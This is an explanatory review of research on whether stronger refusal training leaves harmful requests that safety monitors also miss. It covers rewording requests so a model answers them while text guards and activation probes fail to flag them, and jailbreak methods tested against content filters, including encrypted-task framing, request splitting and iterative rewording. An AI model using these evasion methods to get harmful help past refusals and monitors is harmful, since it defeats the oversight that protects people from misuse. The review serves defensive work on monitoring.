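# Do refusal defences push attackers towards requests that monitors also miss?

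## What refusals and monitors do, and what the claim says

Large language models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini write text and computer code in reply to requests in ordinary language. Some people ask them for help with fraud, weapons or breaking into computer systems. Developers defend against this misuse mainly by training the model to decline harmful requests and by adding monitors, which are separate systems that flag harmful use when the model fails to decline.

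Refusals and monitors are meant to back each other up. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a company post about one of its Claude models, calls this "defense in depth" and says that each mechanism is imperfect alone but that together they make the model very hard to misuse. This works only if monitors catch a good part of what gets past refusals. The claim is that they may not, and that firmer refusals can make the problem worse. A model that reliably refuses openly harmful requests still answers some disguised ones, and its refusals may lead users to disguise theirs. If monitors are also weakest on disguised requests, both defences are weak against the same requests.

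### Refusal training

Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes the method OpenAI used for o1 and o3, two models that write out their reasoning before they answer. In the first stage, developers add a safety policy to each training prompt, have a model reason about the policy and answer, and discard examples whose answers a judge model rates unsafe. They then remove the policy from the prompts and train on the remaining examples, so that the model learns to apply the policy without seeing it. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model generates answers and receives a reward that depends on whether it refused correctly.

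This treats every request as either safe or unsafe, based on the intent its wording implies. Yuan and colleagues illustrate the weakness with two prompts that sought the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance. The model o3 fully answered the one that read like an engineering exercise but refused the one that began by asking how to light the material. A surface-level refusal is one that depends more on how a request is worded than on what it would achieve. Prompts like these two differ in what Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, calls explicitness, meaning how directly the wording states its aim, whatever that aim is.

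Refusals have become much harder to bypass since o3. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published just before GPT-6 Astra was released, reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A jailbreak is an input built to make a model answer a request it was trained to refuse. The share that got through therefore fell from 41% to 8.5%. The refusal rate doesn't show whether monitors would have caught that 8.5%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, states that its jailbreak evaluations attack the model directly, without the classifiers that surround it in production.

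### Where the monitors sit

The simplest monitor is a text guard, a classifier that labels a prompt or a response safe or unsafe. In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025) write the standard arrangement as Filter(LLM(Filter(P))). An input filter checks the prompt P and may block it, the model answers any prompt that passes, and an output filter checks the answer and may withhold it.

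A guard that reads the answer alone can miss coded language whose meaning depends on the prompt. The Anthropic paper *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with an "exchange classifier", which checks the response in batches as the model writes it, reading each batch together with the conversation that led to it. It took about 50% more compute to run than the separate input and output guards it replaced. To reduce this, the paper adds a first classifier that uses less compute, screens all traffic and passes roughly 10% of it to the exchange classifier. The first classifier can wrongly flag many harmless requests, because a flag only triggers a second check.

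Activation probes work on different material. As a model processes text it computes a long list of numbers, its activations, for each token (a word or piece of a word). A probe is a small classifier trained on those numbers. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, give the simplest form: multiply the activations x at each of the n tokens by a learned set of weights w and take the average,

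score = (1/n) Σ w·x.

The system then adds a constant, converts the result to a number between 0 and 1, and acts if that number exceeds a chosen cut-off. Since the model computes its activations anyway, the probe is the only extra computation. The Gemini probes in the study check users' inputs for requests for help with cyberattacks, which are hard to distinguish from legitimate security work. In one design, the probe decides alone when its score is very low or very high, and a language model decides the uncertain cases in between. This combination made fewer errors than the language model alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. OpenAI also uses activation classifiers while Astra is answering. If the activations suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the text being sent to the user, and a separate check decides whether to block it or let it continue.

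A reasoning monitor reads the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before it answers or acts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) compared monitors that saw only this reasoning, only the model's actions and final outputs, or all of these. Monitors with access to the reasoning were substantially more informative than those with access to actions alone. Such monitors differ in what they look for. The one around Astra looks mainly for an agent exceeding its user's instructions, for example by moving sensitive data without permission. For harmful requests from users, OpenAI relies on a two-tier system. A fast classifier picks out conversations on sensitive topics, and a "safety reasoner", itself a reasoning model, sorts the responses into categories of threat. Good results in catching a wayward agent from its chain of thought are therefore, by themselves, weak evidence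 that a monitor will catch a malicious user.

Account-level review works across conversations. At OpenAI, accounts that pass set risk thresholds may go to deeper automated review and sometimes to a human reviewer. The consequences range from stricter blocking to a ban. Account-level review is the natural place to look for request splitting, in which a user divides a harmful task into parts that each look harmless.

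Failure correlation is how much more often two defences fail together than they would if their failures were independent. OpenAI trains Astra's biology refusals separately from its classifiers and after-the-fact safeguards "to decorrelate" them. Separate training removes one source of correlation, but two systems trained on different examples may still both learn to identify harmful requests by their blunt wording.

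### Scoring a monitor

Most monitors produce a score and flag a request when the score is above a threshold that the developer chooses. Lowering the threshold raises recall, which is the share of harmful requests that the monitor flags, but it also raises the false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless requests that it flags by mistake.

A monitor's false-positive rate has to be very low because harmless requests vastly outnumber harmful ones. If a monitor with 73% recall and a 1% false-positive rate receives a million harmless requests and 1,000 harmful ones, it flags 10,000 harmless requests and 730 harmful ones. Live systems are stricter. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of their early versions so that about 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot exchanges, would trigger a refusal, and their final system flagged 0.05% of production traffic.

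Providers sometimes accept more false alarms so that fewer dangerous requests slip by. For the launch of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic set its cybersecurity classifiers to block many requests that were probably benign, as a "safety margin". It did much the same in biology, where flagged requests went to a less capable model. Two months after launch, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company rewrote the biology classifier's rules, retrained it, and cut these diversions by about 85%. Retraining can reduce one kind of error without increasing the other, which moving a threshold can't do, but the post gives no figure for how recall on harmful requests changed.

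Researchers often sum up a monitor's performance in a single number, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The curve plots recall against the false-positive rate at every threshold. The area under it equals the chance that the monitor scores a randomly chosen harmful request higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But the AUROC includes thresholds that no provider would use. One probe in Karne's tests had an AUROC of 0.92 on indirectly worded requests, yet at a 1% false-positive rate it flagged only 45% of them, and only 22% of those that the model answered.

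The claim depends on the distinction between answered requests and leaks. An answered request is a harmful request that the model complies with. Karne uses "leak" to mean an answered request that the monitor does not flag. Ordinary recall also counts flags on requests the model would have refused anyway, even though those flags prevent nothing.

Research on attacks has a similar counting problem. The usual measure, attack success rate, is the share of attempts that obtain a harmful answer, and researchers have often computed it for a model without filters. Xin and colleagues argue that an attack should count as a success only if it passes both filters and a judge model finds the final output harmful. They also report a "pass rate", the share of harmful attempts that neither filter flags. Unlike the leak rate, the pass rate includes attempts that the model refused.

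### Three things that "select" can mean

In short, the claim is that strong refusals select for requests that monitors miss. "Select" can refer to at least three processes, which have different consequences and need different evidence.

In filtering, attackers don't change their behaviour. They send the same requests before and after the developer hardens the model, but the hardened model refuses most of the blunt ones, so the requests it still answers are more often indirect and, on average, harder to spot. Filtering also covers attackers who disguise their aims from the start. Anthropic writes that sophisticated actors know how to make dangerous biological work look like ordinary research, and someone who does so in a first message is not reacting to a refusal.

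In adaptation, the user responds to a refusal by rewording the request, encoding it, splitting it up or supplying an innocent reason, and then trying again. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks Across Multiple Sessions* is a news report on findings by the security group Cisco Talos. It describes a bulk-mail operation in which a model first described the activity as close to phishing, but dropped the objection after one unverified claim that the recipients were the operator's own users.

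In displacement, the user goes elsewhere. The same report also describes an operator who, when a model refused, switched to an uncensored one in the middle of the operation and got the work done there. Such a user never has to find wording that gets past the first provider's monitors.

### A worked example

An invented example shows how much these processes can differ. Suppose that 1,000 harmful requests reach a model, 600 of them blunt and 400 indirect. A monitor misses 5% of the blunt requests and 60% of the indirect ones. For simplicity, suppose that within each kind the monitor is no more likely to miss a request the model answers than one the model refuses.

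A weakly refusing model answers 300 blunt requests and 200 indirect ones, half of each kind. The monitor misses 15 of the blunt requests and 120 of the indirect ones, so there are 135 leaks, or 27% of the 500 answered requests.

The developer now hardens the model, mostly against blunt wording. The model then answers 2% of blunt requests (12) and 45% of indirect ones (180), or 192 in total. About 109 of these 192 (57%) leak, and nearly all of those are indirect.

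On answered requests, the monitor's recall has dropped from 73% to 43%, so the share it misses has doubled, while the number of leaks has fallen by about a fifth. The monitor itself has not changed. Its recall on the full 1,000 requests is 73% in both cases, so a standard benchmark would show no difference.

Some blunt askers may respond to the hardening by rewording their requests. A blunt request to the hardened model has a 0.1% chance of leaking (2% × 5%), while the same request in indirect wording has a 27% chance (45% × 60%), so each user who rewords adds about 0.27 leaks. If nobody rewords, hardening reduces leaks from 135 to 108.6, a difference of 26.4. That reduction is cancelled once about 98 of the 600 blunt askers reword (26.4 ÷ 0.27), or roughly one in six.

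| Situation | Requests answered | Leaks | Share of answered requests that leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly refusing model | 500 | 135 | 27% |
| Hardened model, nobody rewords | 192 | 109 | 57% |
| Hardened model, 98 blunt askers reword | 234 | 135 | 58% |
| Hardened model, all 600 reword | 450 | 270 | 60% |

In any case between the last two rows, hardening has reduced harmful answers but increased undetected ones. Whether the provider is better or worse off depends on what a flag does. If a flag blocks the response, only leaks reach users, so the bottom row is twice as bad as the top one. If the monitor only records responses for later review, users receive every answer, so the fall from 500 to 450 harmful answers is a small gain, but more of them go undetected.

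The problem in the example comes from uneven hardening, so the result depends on how often the hardened model answers indirect requests. If it answered fewer than 22.5% of them, instead of 45%, leaks would stay below 135 even if all 600 users reworded their requests.

Displacement also has a break-even point. Suppose nobody rewords their requests, but some blunt askers move to a model that answers everything and has no monitor. Each of them is then certain to get an undetected answer, so 27 departures are enough to push total leaks across both models above 135. The first provider's logs would still show about 109 leaks, so the change would look successful to that provider.

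### What each version predicts

The filtering version predicts that, on a fixed set of requests, a monitor's recall on the ones the model answers will fall as refusals get stronger. It does not predict more leaks, because filtering can only remove them as long as hardening does not cause the model to answer anything it used to refuse. Researchers can test this version on a benchmark by running the same prompts through a weaker and a stronger model behind the same monitor. The prediction fails if recall on answered requests holds steady, which would happen if the stronger model had cut its answers to blunt and indirect requests in the same proportion, or if the monitor caught both kinds equally well.

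In the adaptation version of the claim, hardening *produces* attacks that monitors miss. This version requires more than filtering does, because enough refused users must try again and their new wording must get past both the model and the monitor. If it is true, leaks should rise after a hardening, or at least fall by less than the fixed-benchmark result implies, and the new leaks should come from people whose earlier requests were refused. Evidence that most refused users give up would count against it, as would evidence that monitors flag reworded requests about as often as blunt ones. A fixed set of prompts cannot test this version, because its prompts do not change in response to refusals. Tests with adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs or optimises with knowledge of the defence, come closer, but they show only what a determined attacker can do and not how many real users would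 try. Adaptation also has a weakness that filtering lacks, because the user's first, blunt attempt stays in the account's history, where a reviewer can find it even if every later request looks innocent.

If refusals mostly displace attackers to more permissive models, harmful traffic to the hardened model should shrink without a matching rise in disguised requests there, and misuse of the permissive models should grow. The hardened model's provider would see the same pattern in its own records if attackers had stopped altogether. Distinguishing displacement from this kind of deterrence requires outside evidence, such as investigations that follow one group of attackers across several models. The displacement explanation would be wrong if the attackers who left gave up, or if the models they turned to were too weak to help them. If it is right, better monitors around the hardened model will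 do little about the displaced misuse, because those requests no longer pass through them.

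## The case that refusals and monitors share a blind spot

The filtering version of the claim predicts that monitors do worst on the harmful requests a model answers. Karne tested this by giving a model the same requests in several wordings and running seven monitors on the same texts. The monitors tended to miss the same wordings that the model answered. This is the strongest evidence so far that the two defences share a weakness.

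### One request in three wordings

Karne used 647 requests from three public benchmarks of harmful prompts. A language model, Claude Opus 5, rated how explicit each request was on a ten-point scale and wrote two more versions, so that each request had an indirect, a direct and a blunt wording. The indirect wording implies the aim, the direct one states it plainly, and the blunt one states it without softening it. Claude Opus 5 and a second model checked that all three asked for the same thing in the same detail. Karne kept a set only if both models agreed that the request had not changed and their average explicitness score rose by at least two points from each wording to the next.

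Two people then checked 100 of the sets. One judged that all three versions made the same request in 97% of sets, and the other in 100%. They picked the indirect version as the least explicit in 88% and 83% of sets. They had more trouble telling direct from blunt, and got the whole order right in 38% and 33% of sets, compared with 17% expected from guessing. Comparisons between the indirect wording and the other two are therefore more reliable than comparisons between direct and blunt. Length probably doesn't explain the results, because the direct versions are the shortest and the indirect ones the longest, yet the results for the direct versions fall in the middle.

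Only 14 of the 647 requests were indirect in the original benchmarks, so a language model wrote nearly all the indirect versions, and real users may phrase such requests differently. Biology is also thinly covered. Karne started with 714 requests and lost 67, including 29, most of them biological, that Claude refused to rewrite.

The model tested was Gemma-4-31B-IT, a Google model whose weights anyone can download. Each version was sent to it eight times as a single message, with its reasoning mode off, and counted as answered if at least one reply complied. This measure suits a user who is willing to retry several times, but it overstates how often a single attempt would succeed.

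Four of the monitors were text guards that read only the prompt: Llama Guard 3, WildGuard, Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard. Two were probes trained on Gemma's activations. The last, Latent Guard, checks whether a prompt's activations are closer to the average for 100 harmful prompts or for 100 harmless ones. Karne set each monitor's threshold to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts from WildChat, and kept that threshold for all three wordings.

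### Answers rise as flags fall

Gemma answered 12 of the 647 requests in their blunt wording, 71 in their direct wording and 340 in their indirect wording. Karne calls a request "flipped" if the model refused it in all eight tries in one wording and answered it in a softer one. In total, 344 requests flipped between the blunt wording and a softer one, and Gemma had also refused 284 of those in the direct wording.

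To check whether a softened request is simply a milder one that the model is right to answer, Karne graded the answers against the original request instead of the softened text. For 297 of the 344 flipped requests (86%), two automatic graders both rated at least one answer harmful. Human annotators were harsher. On a sample of 200 answers, one found that every answer they rated gave the user what the original request had asked for in usable form, and the other found this for 194.

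The table shows the opposite pattern for the monitors. Its two middle columns divide the indirect requests into the 307 that Gemma refused and the 340 that it answered.

| Monitor | Blunt requests flagged | Indirect requests flagged | Recall on refused indirect requests | Recall on answered indirect requests | Flipped requests missed (of 344) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 94% | 15% | 26% | 4% | 321 |
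| Qwen3Guard | 99% | 40% | 55% | 26% | 245 |
| WildGuard | 99% | 54% | 63% | 47% | 177 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 76% | 59% | 63% | 55% | 153 |
| Linear probe | 94% | 43% | 67% | 21% | 270 |
| Attention probe | 99% | 45% | 71% | 22% | 259 |
| Latent Guard | 87% | 44% | 66% | 24% | 261 |

Every monitor flagged refused requests more often than answered ones, by a factor of 1.1 to 6.4. The lowest factor was for gpt-oss-safeguard, which reasons about a written policy before it gives a verdict. When requests were worded indirectly, it flagged answered ones nearly as often as refused ones, but its factor rose to 2.0 when they were worded directly. It still missed 153 of the flipped requests, more than four in ten.

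Even within one style of wording, Gemma answered and refused different requests, so the gap could come from severity. Gemma might answer mild requests while the guards flag serious ones. Karne therefore split the indirect requests into eight categories of harm. Taken together, the four text guards flagged refused requests more often than answered ones in every category, by factors of 1.13 to 1.88. A difference in topic alone is therefore unlikely to explain the gap. Within a topic, though, some harmful tasks may be harder for any system to recognise, however a user words them.

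*GLiGuard* (2026) reports similar misses in its error analysis of another text guard, which failed to catch some indirectly phrased prompts that had no explicit harmful keywords.

### Why standard scores hide the gap

WildGuard has an AUROC of 0.96 on the indirect requests, but at a 1% false-positive rate it catches fewer than half of those that Gemma answers. Most harmless chat is nothing like a harmful request, so an indirect harmful request scores higher than most of it. To be flagged at that false-positive rate, it has to score higher than all but the 1% of harmless prompts that look most harmful. That 1% has almost no effect on the AUROC. A monitor that caught no harmful requests at false-positive rates up to 1%, and all of them above that, would still have an AUROC of 0.99.

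The benchmarks' wording adds to the problem. Of the 647 original requests, 335 were blunt and 298 were direct, and Gemma answered only 60 of the 647 as written. A guard's recall on such a benchmark therefore mostly measures how often it catches requests that the model would have refused.

Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, give a different reason for counting a guard's catches separately from the model's refusals. With the same guard, models and requests, the guard's share of all refusals was 0%, between 41% and 45%, or 99%, depending on what text reached the guard. In one test, 91 of 100 replies were refusals, and the guard produced none of them. Someone who looked only at the total could have credited the guard with refusals that came from the model.

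A provider could also loosen the monitor's threshold. Karne reran the monitors at false-positive rates from 0.1% to 10%, and refused requests remained easier to catch than answered ones at every rate. But at 10%, WildGuard missed 39 flipped requests instead of 177 and the attention probe missed 93 instead of 259, while Llama Guard 3 still missed 272. No provider would block a tenth of ordinary conversations, but a provider could send that tenth to a second, more careful classifier, as Anthropic does. The shared blind spot would then matter less at the first stage, and the outcome would depend on whether the second classifier has it too.

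The number of missed requests also depends on the harmless traffic used to set the thresholds. When Karne set them on prompts from a different collection of real chats, where the monitors raised more false alarms, WildGuard missed 258 flipped requests and Qwen3Guard missed 330. The exact counts are therefore weak evidence about any particular product. The direction of the result was still the same for every monitor, and the gap between refused and answered requests widened.

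### Why a second monitor added little

If one monitor misses a request, another might catch it. Karne tried all 21 pairs of the seven monitors, flagging a request if either monitor did. With each monitor at its 1% false-alarm threshold, the best pair, WildGuard with gpt-oss-safeguard, missed 108 flipped requests, while gpt-oss-safeguard alone missed 153. But the two monitors raise different false alarms, so together they flagged 1.8% of harmless prompts. On its own, gpt-oss-safeguard missed 116 when its threshold was loosened to flag the same 1.8%.

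When Karne held each pair to a combined 1%, no pair beat the best single monitor. The best pair missed 163, and all seven monitors together missed 184. Averaging the two monitors' scores, instead of flagging whatever either one flagged, beat the best single monitor for only one pair, which missed 133.

Stacking seems to fail more because of the false-alarm budget than because the monitors miss the same kind of requests, which is Karne's explanation. For two monitors with different false alarms to stay within 1% together, each must drop to roughly 0.5%, and at 0.5% WildGuard alone misses 221 flipped requests instead of 177. The overlap in what the monitors miss has a smaller effect. If the failures of WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard were independent, the pair would miss 149 flipped requests at its stricter thresholds, and it missed 163. Fifteen of the 21 pairs missed more than they would if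 their failures were independent, by at most 23 requests.

The monitors still share a weakness, because indirect wording lowers every monitor's recall. Nearly all the flipped requests are indirect when Gemma answers them, and once that common cause is held fixed, the monitors' remaining mistakes are close to independent. In ordinary traffic, which mixes blunt and indirect requests, their failures would overlap much more.

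### Explicitness read as harm

Karne's explanation is that the model and the monitors both treat explicit wording as a sign of harm. To look for this inside Gemma, Karne subtracted the average activations for 100 harmless prompts from the average for 100 harmful ones to get a "harm direction". A new prompt's harm reading is how far its activations lie along this direction, measured in standard deviations of the readings for ordinary harmless prompts.

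Requests that Gemma refused had average readings from 3.1 in the indirect wording to 4.9 in the blunt one. Requests that it answered averaged between 1.2 and 1.5 in every wording. The reading of a flipped request fell by 3.8 units on average between its blunt version and the version that Gemma answered, although the request had not changed. Latent Guard applies a threshold of 2.1 to this reading, so most answered requests fall below it. The pattern was similar inside Qwen3Guard, where the readings of flipped requests fell by 2.1 units on that guard's own scale.

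These readings show that wording and apparent harm move together. To test whether wording itself changes a verdict, Karne used steering, which means adding a chosen vector to a model's activations while it processes a text. The vector came from half of the requests. For each one, Karne subtracted the activations h for the indirect version from those for the blunt version and averaged the differences:

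e = average of [h(blunt) − h(indirect)].

Karne rescaled e to the usual size of such a shift, then added it to Qwen3Guard's activations, changing h to h + αe. At α = 1, this equals one average step from indirect to blunt. Karne tested this on the indirect requests that Gemma had answered in the other half, without changing the text the guard received.

Without the push, the guard flagged 26% of these requests. It flagged 57% at α = 0.2, 91% at α = 0.5 and 100% at α = 1. A random vector of the same size left the rate between 26% and 28%, so the effect depended on the direction of the push.

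The push might still have worked by adding information about harm, since blunt versions of harmful requests state the harm openly. But when Karne removed the part of the vector that lay along the guard's harm direction, the flag rate still reached 57% at α = 0.5 and 85% at α = 1. When the vector came from indirect and blunt versions of 450 harmless prompts, the rate reached 70% and 96% at the same values of α. This last result is the strongest evidence against this explanation, because a harmless request does not become harmful when a user asks it bluntly. A guard that responded only to harm should have reacted to that vector about as weakly as to the random one.

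The test covered only one guard, and removing a single direction can leave information about harm elsewhere in the activations, as Karne acknowledges. The reported flag rates are also all for harmful requests, so they don't show whether bluntness makes the guard flag any request or only those that already look somewhat harmful. Steering harmless requests in the same way would help to distinguish these possibilities.

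Some evidence suggests that safety training itself teaches models to rely on wording. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) removed the harmful cues from harmful training queries and found that safety-trained models often refused what was left, though less often as the wording moved further from the original query. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, trace part of the problem to stock refusal phrases. They trained four base models, which had no earlier instruction training, on refusals with and without such phrases. After training on explanations alone, Llama-3.1-8B answered 71% of a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, compared with 39% after training on explanations that followed a stock refusal. Both versions answered 2% of the requests in AdvBench, a set of plainly harmful prompts. Training on the same phrase for every harmful request does little to teach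 the model what is wrong with each one.

But individual words are probably not the main cue. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) compared plainly stated harmful requests with and without trigger words. A small Qwen model refused them all, and its internal harm score was practically identical for the two kinds. A second small model refused 66% of the requests with trigger words and 59% of those without. These results fit Karne's account only if explicitness means how openly the whole request states its aim. The indirect versions may supply an innocent pretext or a fictional frame, which is a bigger change than avoiding certain words.

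### Training a guard to ignore wording

If guards have learned to rely on wording, fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples) might correct them. Karne split the 647 requests into 450 for training and 197 for testing, and fine-tuned versions of Qwen3Guard on different examples. Karne then reset each version's threshold to flag 1% of the same harmless WildChat prompts. The main test was recall on the 105 held-out indirect requests that Gemma answers.

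Before any added training, the guard had a recall of .24. Training it on the 450 harmful requests in their original wording, alongside ordinary harmless prompts, raised recall to .42. Training it instead on all three wordings of each harmful request raised recall to .98, and the guard caught all 88 held-out flipped requests. But it also flagged 16% of harmless requests in indirect wording, up from 0.6%, because every indirect example in its training was labelled "unsafe" and it had learned to associate indirect wording itself with harm.

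Karne then replaced the ordinary harmless prompts with 450 harmless requests, each also in three wordings. False alarms on indirect harmless requests fell to 1.1%, and recall stayed at .89. Both labels now included indirect and blunt wording, so neither wording could serve as a shortcut for telling the labels apart.

The trained guard still flagged more harmless questions that contain a violent or criminal-sounding word, such as a programmer's question about how to "kill" a process. Before this training, the guard flagged 0.4% of the 250 such prompts in a test set called XSTest, and the version trained on both sets of rewrites flagged 9.4%. The rewrites did not cause this increase, since training on the original harmful wording alone had raised the rate to 13.7%.

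Developers usually deal with false alarms like these by adding hard negatives, harmless examples that resemble harmful ones. Deployed systems do raise such false alarms. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5 on the hard set of OR-Bench, a collection of harmless prompts that look harmful. The provider's classifier blocked 17.4% of them, and the model itself refused another 6.2%.

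In Karne's experiment, adding hard negatives from OR-Bench to the training data did more harm than good. With 1,350 of them added, the guard trained on harmful requests in their original wording saw its recall fall from 42% to 4%. OR-Bench prompts are mostly indirect requests on sensitive subjects, all labelled "safe", and many disguised harmful requests look much the same. The guard learned to pass requests in that style, whether or not they were harmful. The version trained on both sets of rewrites kept its recall of 91% on the held-out requests, but its average recall on 24 other benchmarks of harmful prompts fell from 55% to 44%, the same as the guard's average before any of this training.

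A final version used a second set of 450 harmless requests, which all contained alarming words and again came in three wordings. It also added a penalty for moving the guard's verdict on a harmless prompt away from the original guard's. This halved the false alarms on XSTest.

| Training examples for Qwen3Guard | Recall on answered indirect requests | Indirect harmless requests flagged | XSTest prompts flagged | Average recall on 24 other benchmarks |
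|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untouched guard) | .24 | 0.6% | 0.4% | 44% |
| Harmful requests, original wording | .42 | 0.2% | 13.7% | 46% |
| The same, plus OR-Bench hard negatives | .04 | 0.0% | 9.6% | 33% |
| Harmful requests in three wordings | .98 | 16.1% | 11.2% | 64% |
| Harmful and harmless requests in three wordings | .89 | 1.1% | 9.4% | 55% |
| The same, plus OR-Bench hard negatives | .91 | 2.1% | 8.3% | 44% |
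| Harmful, harmless and alarming-word requests in three wordings, plus penalty | .88 | 1.1% | 4.8% | 52% |

The experiment also worked on a second guard, Llama Guard 3. With harmful rewrites alone, its recall rose from .05 to .99, but it also flagged 38% of indirect harmless requests. Adding harmless rewrites cut these false alarms to 1.3% and lowered recall to .91.

The retraining also shows that most of the indirect requests contained enough information for a guard to separate harmful from harmless ones. Without this evidence, the guard's misses in the study might have seemed reasonable, because a monitor sees only text and an innocent person could have written some of these requests. If the wording had hidden the aim, no amount of training could have separated the two kinds, but the retrained guard separated them well. Moving the threshold could not have achieved this, since the original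 guard caught only 68% of the answered indirect requests even at a 10% false-positive rate.

That separation was easier than the one a provider faces, because the harmless rewrites came from ordinary chats, whereas a provider has to tell malicious requests from legitimate ones on the same subject. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes training data closer to that problem, which pairs each kind of harmful request with a harmless one that has the same topic and much of the same vocabulary but a legitimate purpose. The same procedure also produced Karne's training and test rewrites, which probably inflates the .89. On prompts from other benchmarks that use persuasion to get an answer, the guard trained on both sets of rewrites caught 36%, compared with 8% for the original guard. The training therefore helped on these prompts too, but the guard still missed most of them.

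The blind spot therefore seems to come from how developers have trained guards so far, which makes it less likely to persist in future monitors. That doesn't help a provider whose current guard was never trained on such data.

### Whether more refusal training widens the gap

Karne's main experiment shows filtering rather than adaptation, because it has no attacker who responds to refusals. It covers only single messages in English, sent to one model. It also tests only one level of refusal training, so it can't show that further refusal training would increase the monitors' miss rate.

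In the same study, Karne repeated the text-guard tests with Qwen3-32B, which refuses less than Gemma, and the results give a rough indication. Qwen answered 27 requests when they were worded bluntly, 114 when worded directly and 482 when worded indirectly, and 470 requests flipped.

| Guard | Flipped requests missed with Gemma, the stricter model (of 344) | Flipped requests missed with Qwen3-32B (of 470) |
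|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 321 (93%) | 422 (90%) |
| Qwen3Guard | 245 (71%) | 293 (62%) |
| WildGuard | 177 (51%) | 229 (49%) |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 153 (44%) | 195 (41%) |

With the stricter model, every guard let through fewer harmful requests but missed a larger share of those that flipped. Filtering would produce both results. But three of the four differences in share are only about three percentage points, small enough to be due to chance, and the two models differ in much more than their refusal training.

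A cleaner comparison would use copies of one base model that differ only in their amount of refusal training. No published study appears to have run monitors on such copies. Kim and Kim come closest, but in their main comparison they gave copies of the same base models different kinds of refusal training and kept the amount at 256 safety examples. They also did not test monitors.

Their results do suggest that the kind of refusal training matters. They trained one copy of Mistral-7B only on stock refusals and another only on explanations. Both rarely answered plainly harmful requests. The stock-refusal copy answered 5% on one benchmark and 1% on another, and the explanation copy answered 4% and 6%. On four benchmarks that include disguised requests, the stock-refusal copy answered 27% on average and the explanation copy 15%. A developer who tested only blunt requests would have rated the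 two about equally safe, although the stock-refusal copy leaves far more disguised requests for a monitor to catch. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) also holds the base model and training data fixed, but it compares training objectives, so it does not settle whether the amount of refusal training matters either.

All seven of Karne's monitors judged the request before there was any answer to read. Most of the flipped requests drew answers that the graders rated harmful, and a guard that reads answers could have caught some of those even when the request looked innocent. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) found that such guards take shortcuts too, tending to treat refusal language in a reply as a sign that the reply is safe. But a harmful answer has to contain the help the user wanted, and it may be worded directly even if the request was not.

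## The case that filters catch what refusals miss

To get a harmful answer from a model that refuses, an attacker has to change the request, often in ways that a filter can detect. The attacker may wrap the request in a long role-play, encode it, or dictate how the reply must begin. Ordinary users rarely write like that, so a separate filter can flag the attempt even when the disguise works on the model. If the filter misses the request, a filter can still catch the harmful answer. On this view, most attempts to beat refusals are easier to spot than the requests Karne tested, which used softened wording and no other attack.

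### Ten attacks against six filters

Xin and colleagues ran the broadest test of this idea. They merged five public benchmarks, removed near-duplicates and kept 417 harmful prompts, each paired with a harmless prompt on the same topic. They ran ten published attack methods against seven models, though not every method against every model. Some methods search automatically for text that makes a model comply, and some use a second language model to reword the request. Others hide the request in fiction or code, break it into fragments, or build up to it over several turns. They tested six filters: OpenAI's moderation service, Llama Guard, PromptGuard, InjecGuard, GradSafe and the model o3, which was asked whether a text was harmful. All of them read both prompts and answers except GradSafe, which reads only prompts.

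One automated method obtained harmful answers in 97% to 99% of attempts on four of the models. OpenAI's service and Llama Guard each flagged every prompt the method used on those models. Testing the models without these filters would have made the method seem almost impossible to stop.

Filtering answers helped most when the attack disguised the prompt. Against GPT-4o, a method that presents the request as an encrypted programming task succeeded 71% of the time. Llama Guard flagged 39% of the method's prompts and 85% of the answers, and 13% of attempts passed both checks. InjecGuard, which looks for signs of manipulation, flagged all the prompts.

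Xin and colleagues conclude that at least one filter can detect nearly every attack method, and that attacks which evade filters better tend to succeed less often. This trade-off appears on Mistral-7B, where Llama Guard flagged between 67% and 100% of the prompts from four methods that succeeded at least 94% of the time, but only 43% of those from a method that succeeded 42% of the time. The trade-off disappears on GPT-4o. The two methods Llama Guard flagged least often, at 38% and 39% of prompts, succeeded 54% and 71% of the time, and only one of the other six methods succeeded more often.

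Small differences in these results deserve little weight, because some of the published figures contradict each other. For one attack on GPT-4-Turbo, Llama Guard flags 92% of prompts, so at most 8% of attempts could pass both checks, but the reported pass rate is 21%.

### What the false alarms explain

The filters also differed greatly in how often they flagged harmless prompts. Xin and colleagues measured this on the original benchmark prompts, without any jailbreak.

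| Filter | Harmful prompts flagged | Harmless prompts on the same topics flagged |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation | 77% | 5% |
| Llama Guard | 96% | 6% |
| InjecGuard | 46% | 6% |
| GradSafe | 98% | 12% |
| o3 | 99% | 14% |
| PromptGuard | 100% | 100% |

PromptGuard flagged every prompt, so its success against jailbreaks is not evidence that it can recognise them. It also makes the headline finding trivial, since a filter that flags every prompt will detect every attack method. Only one other filter, o3, caught almost everything, and it also flagged one in seven harmless prompts. Without those two filters, the defence looks much weaker in some cases. PAIR, a method in which one language model keeps rewording a request until the target answers, got past each of the other four filters in 47% to 50% of its attempts on GPT-4o.

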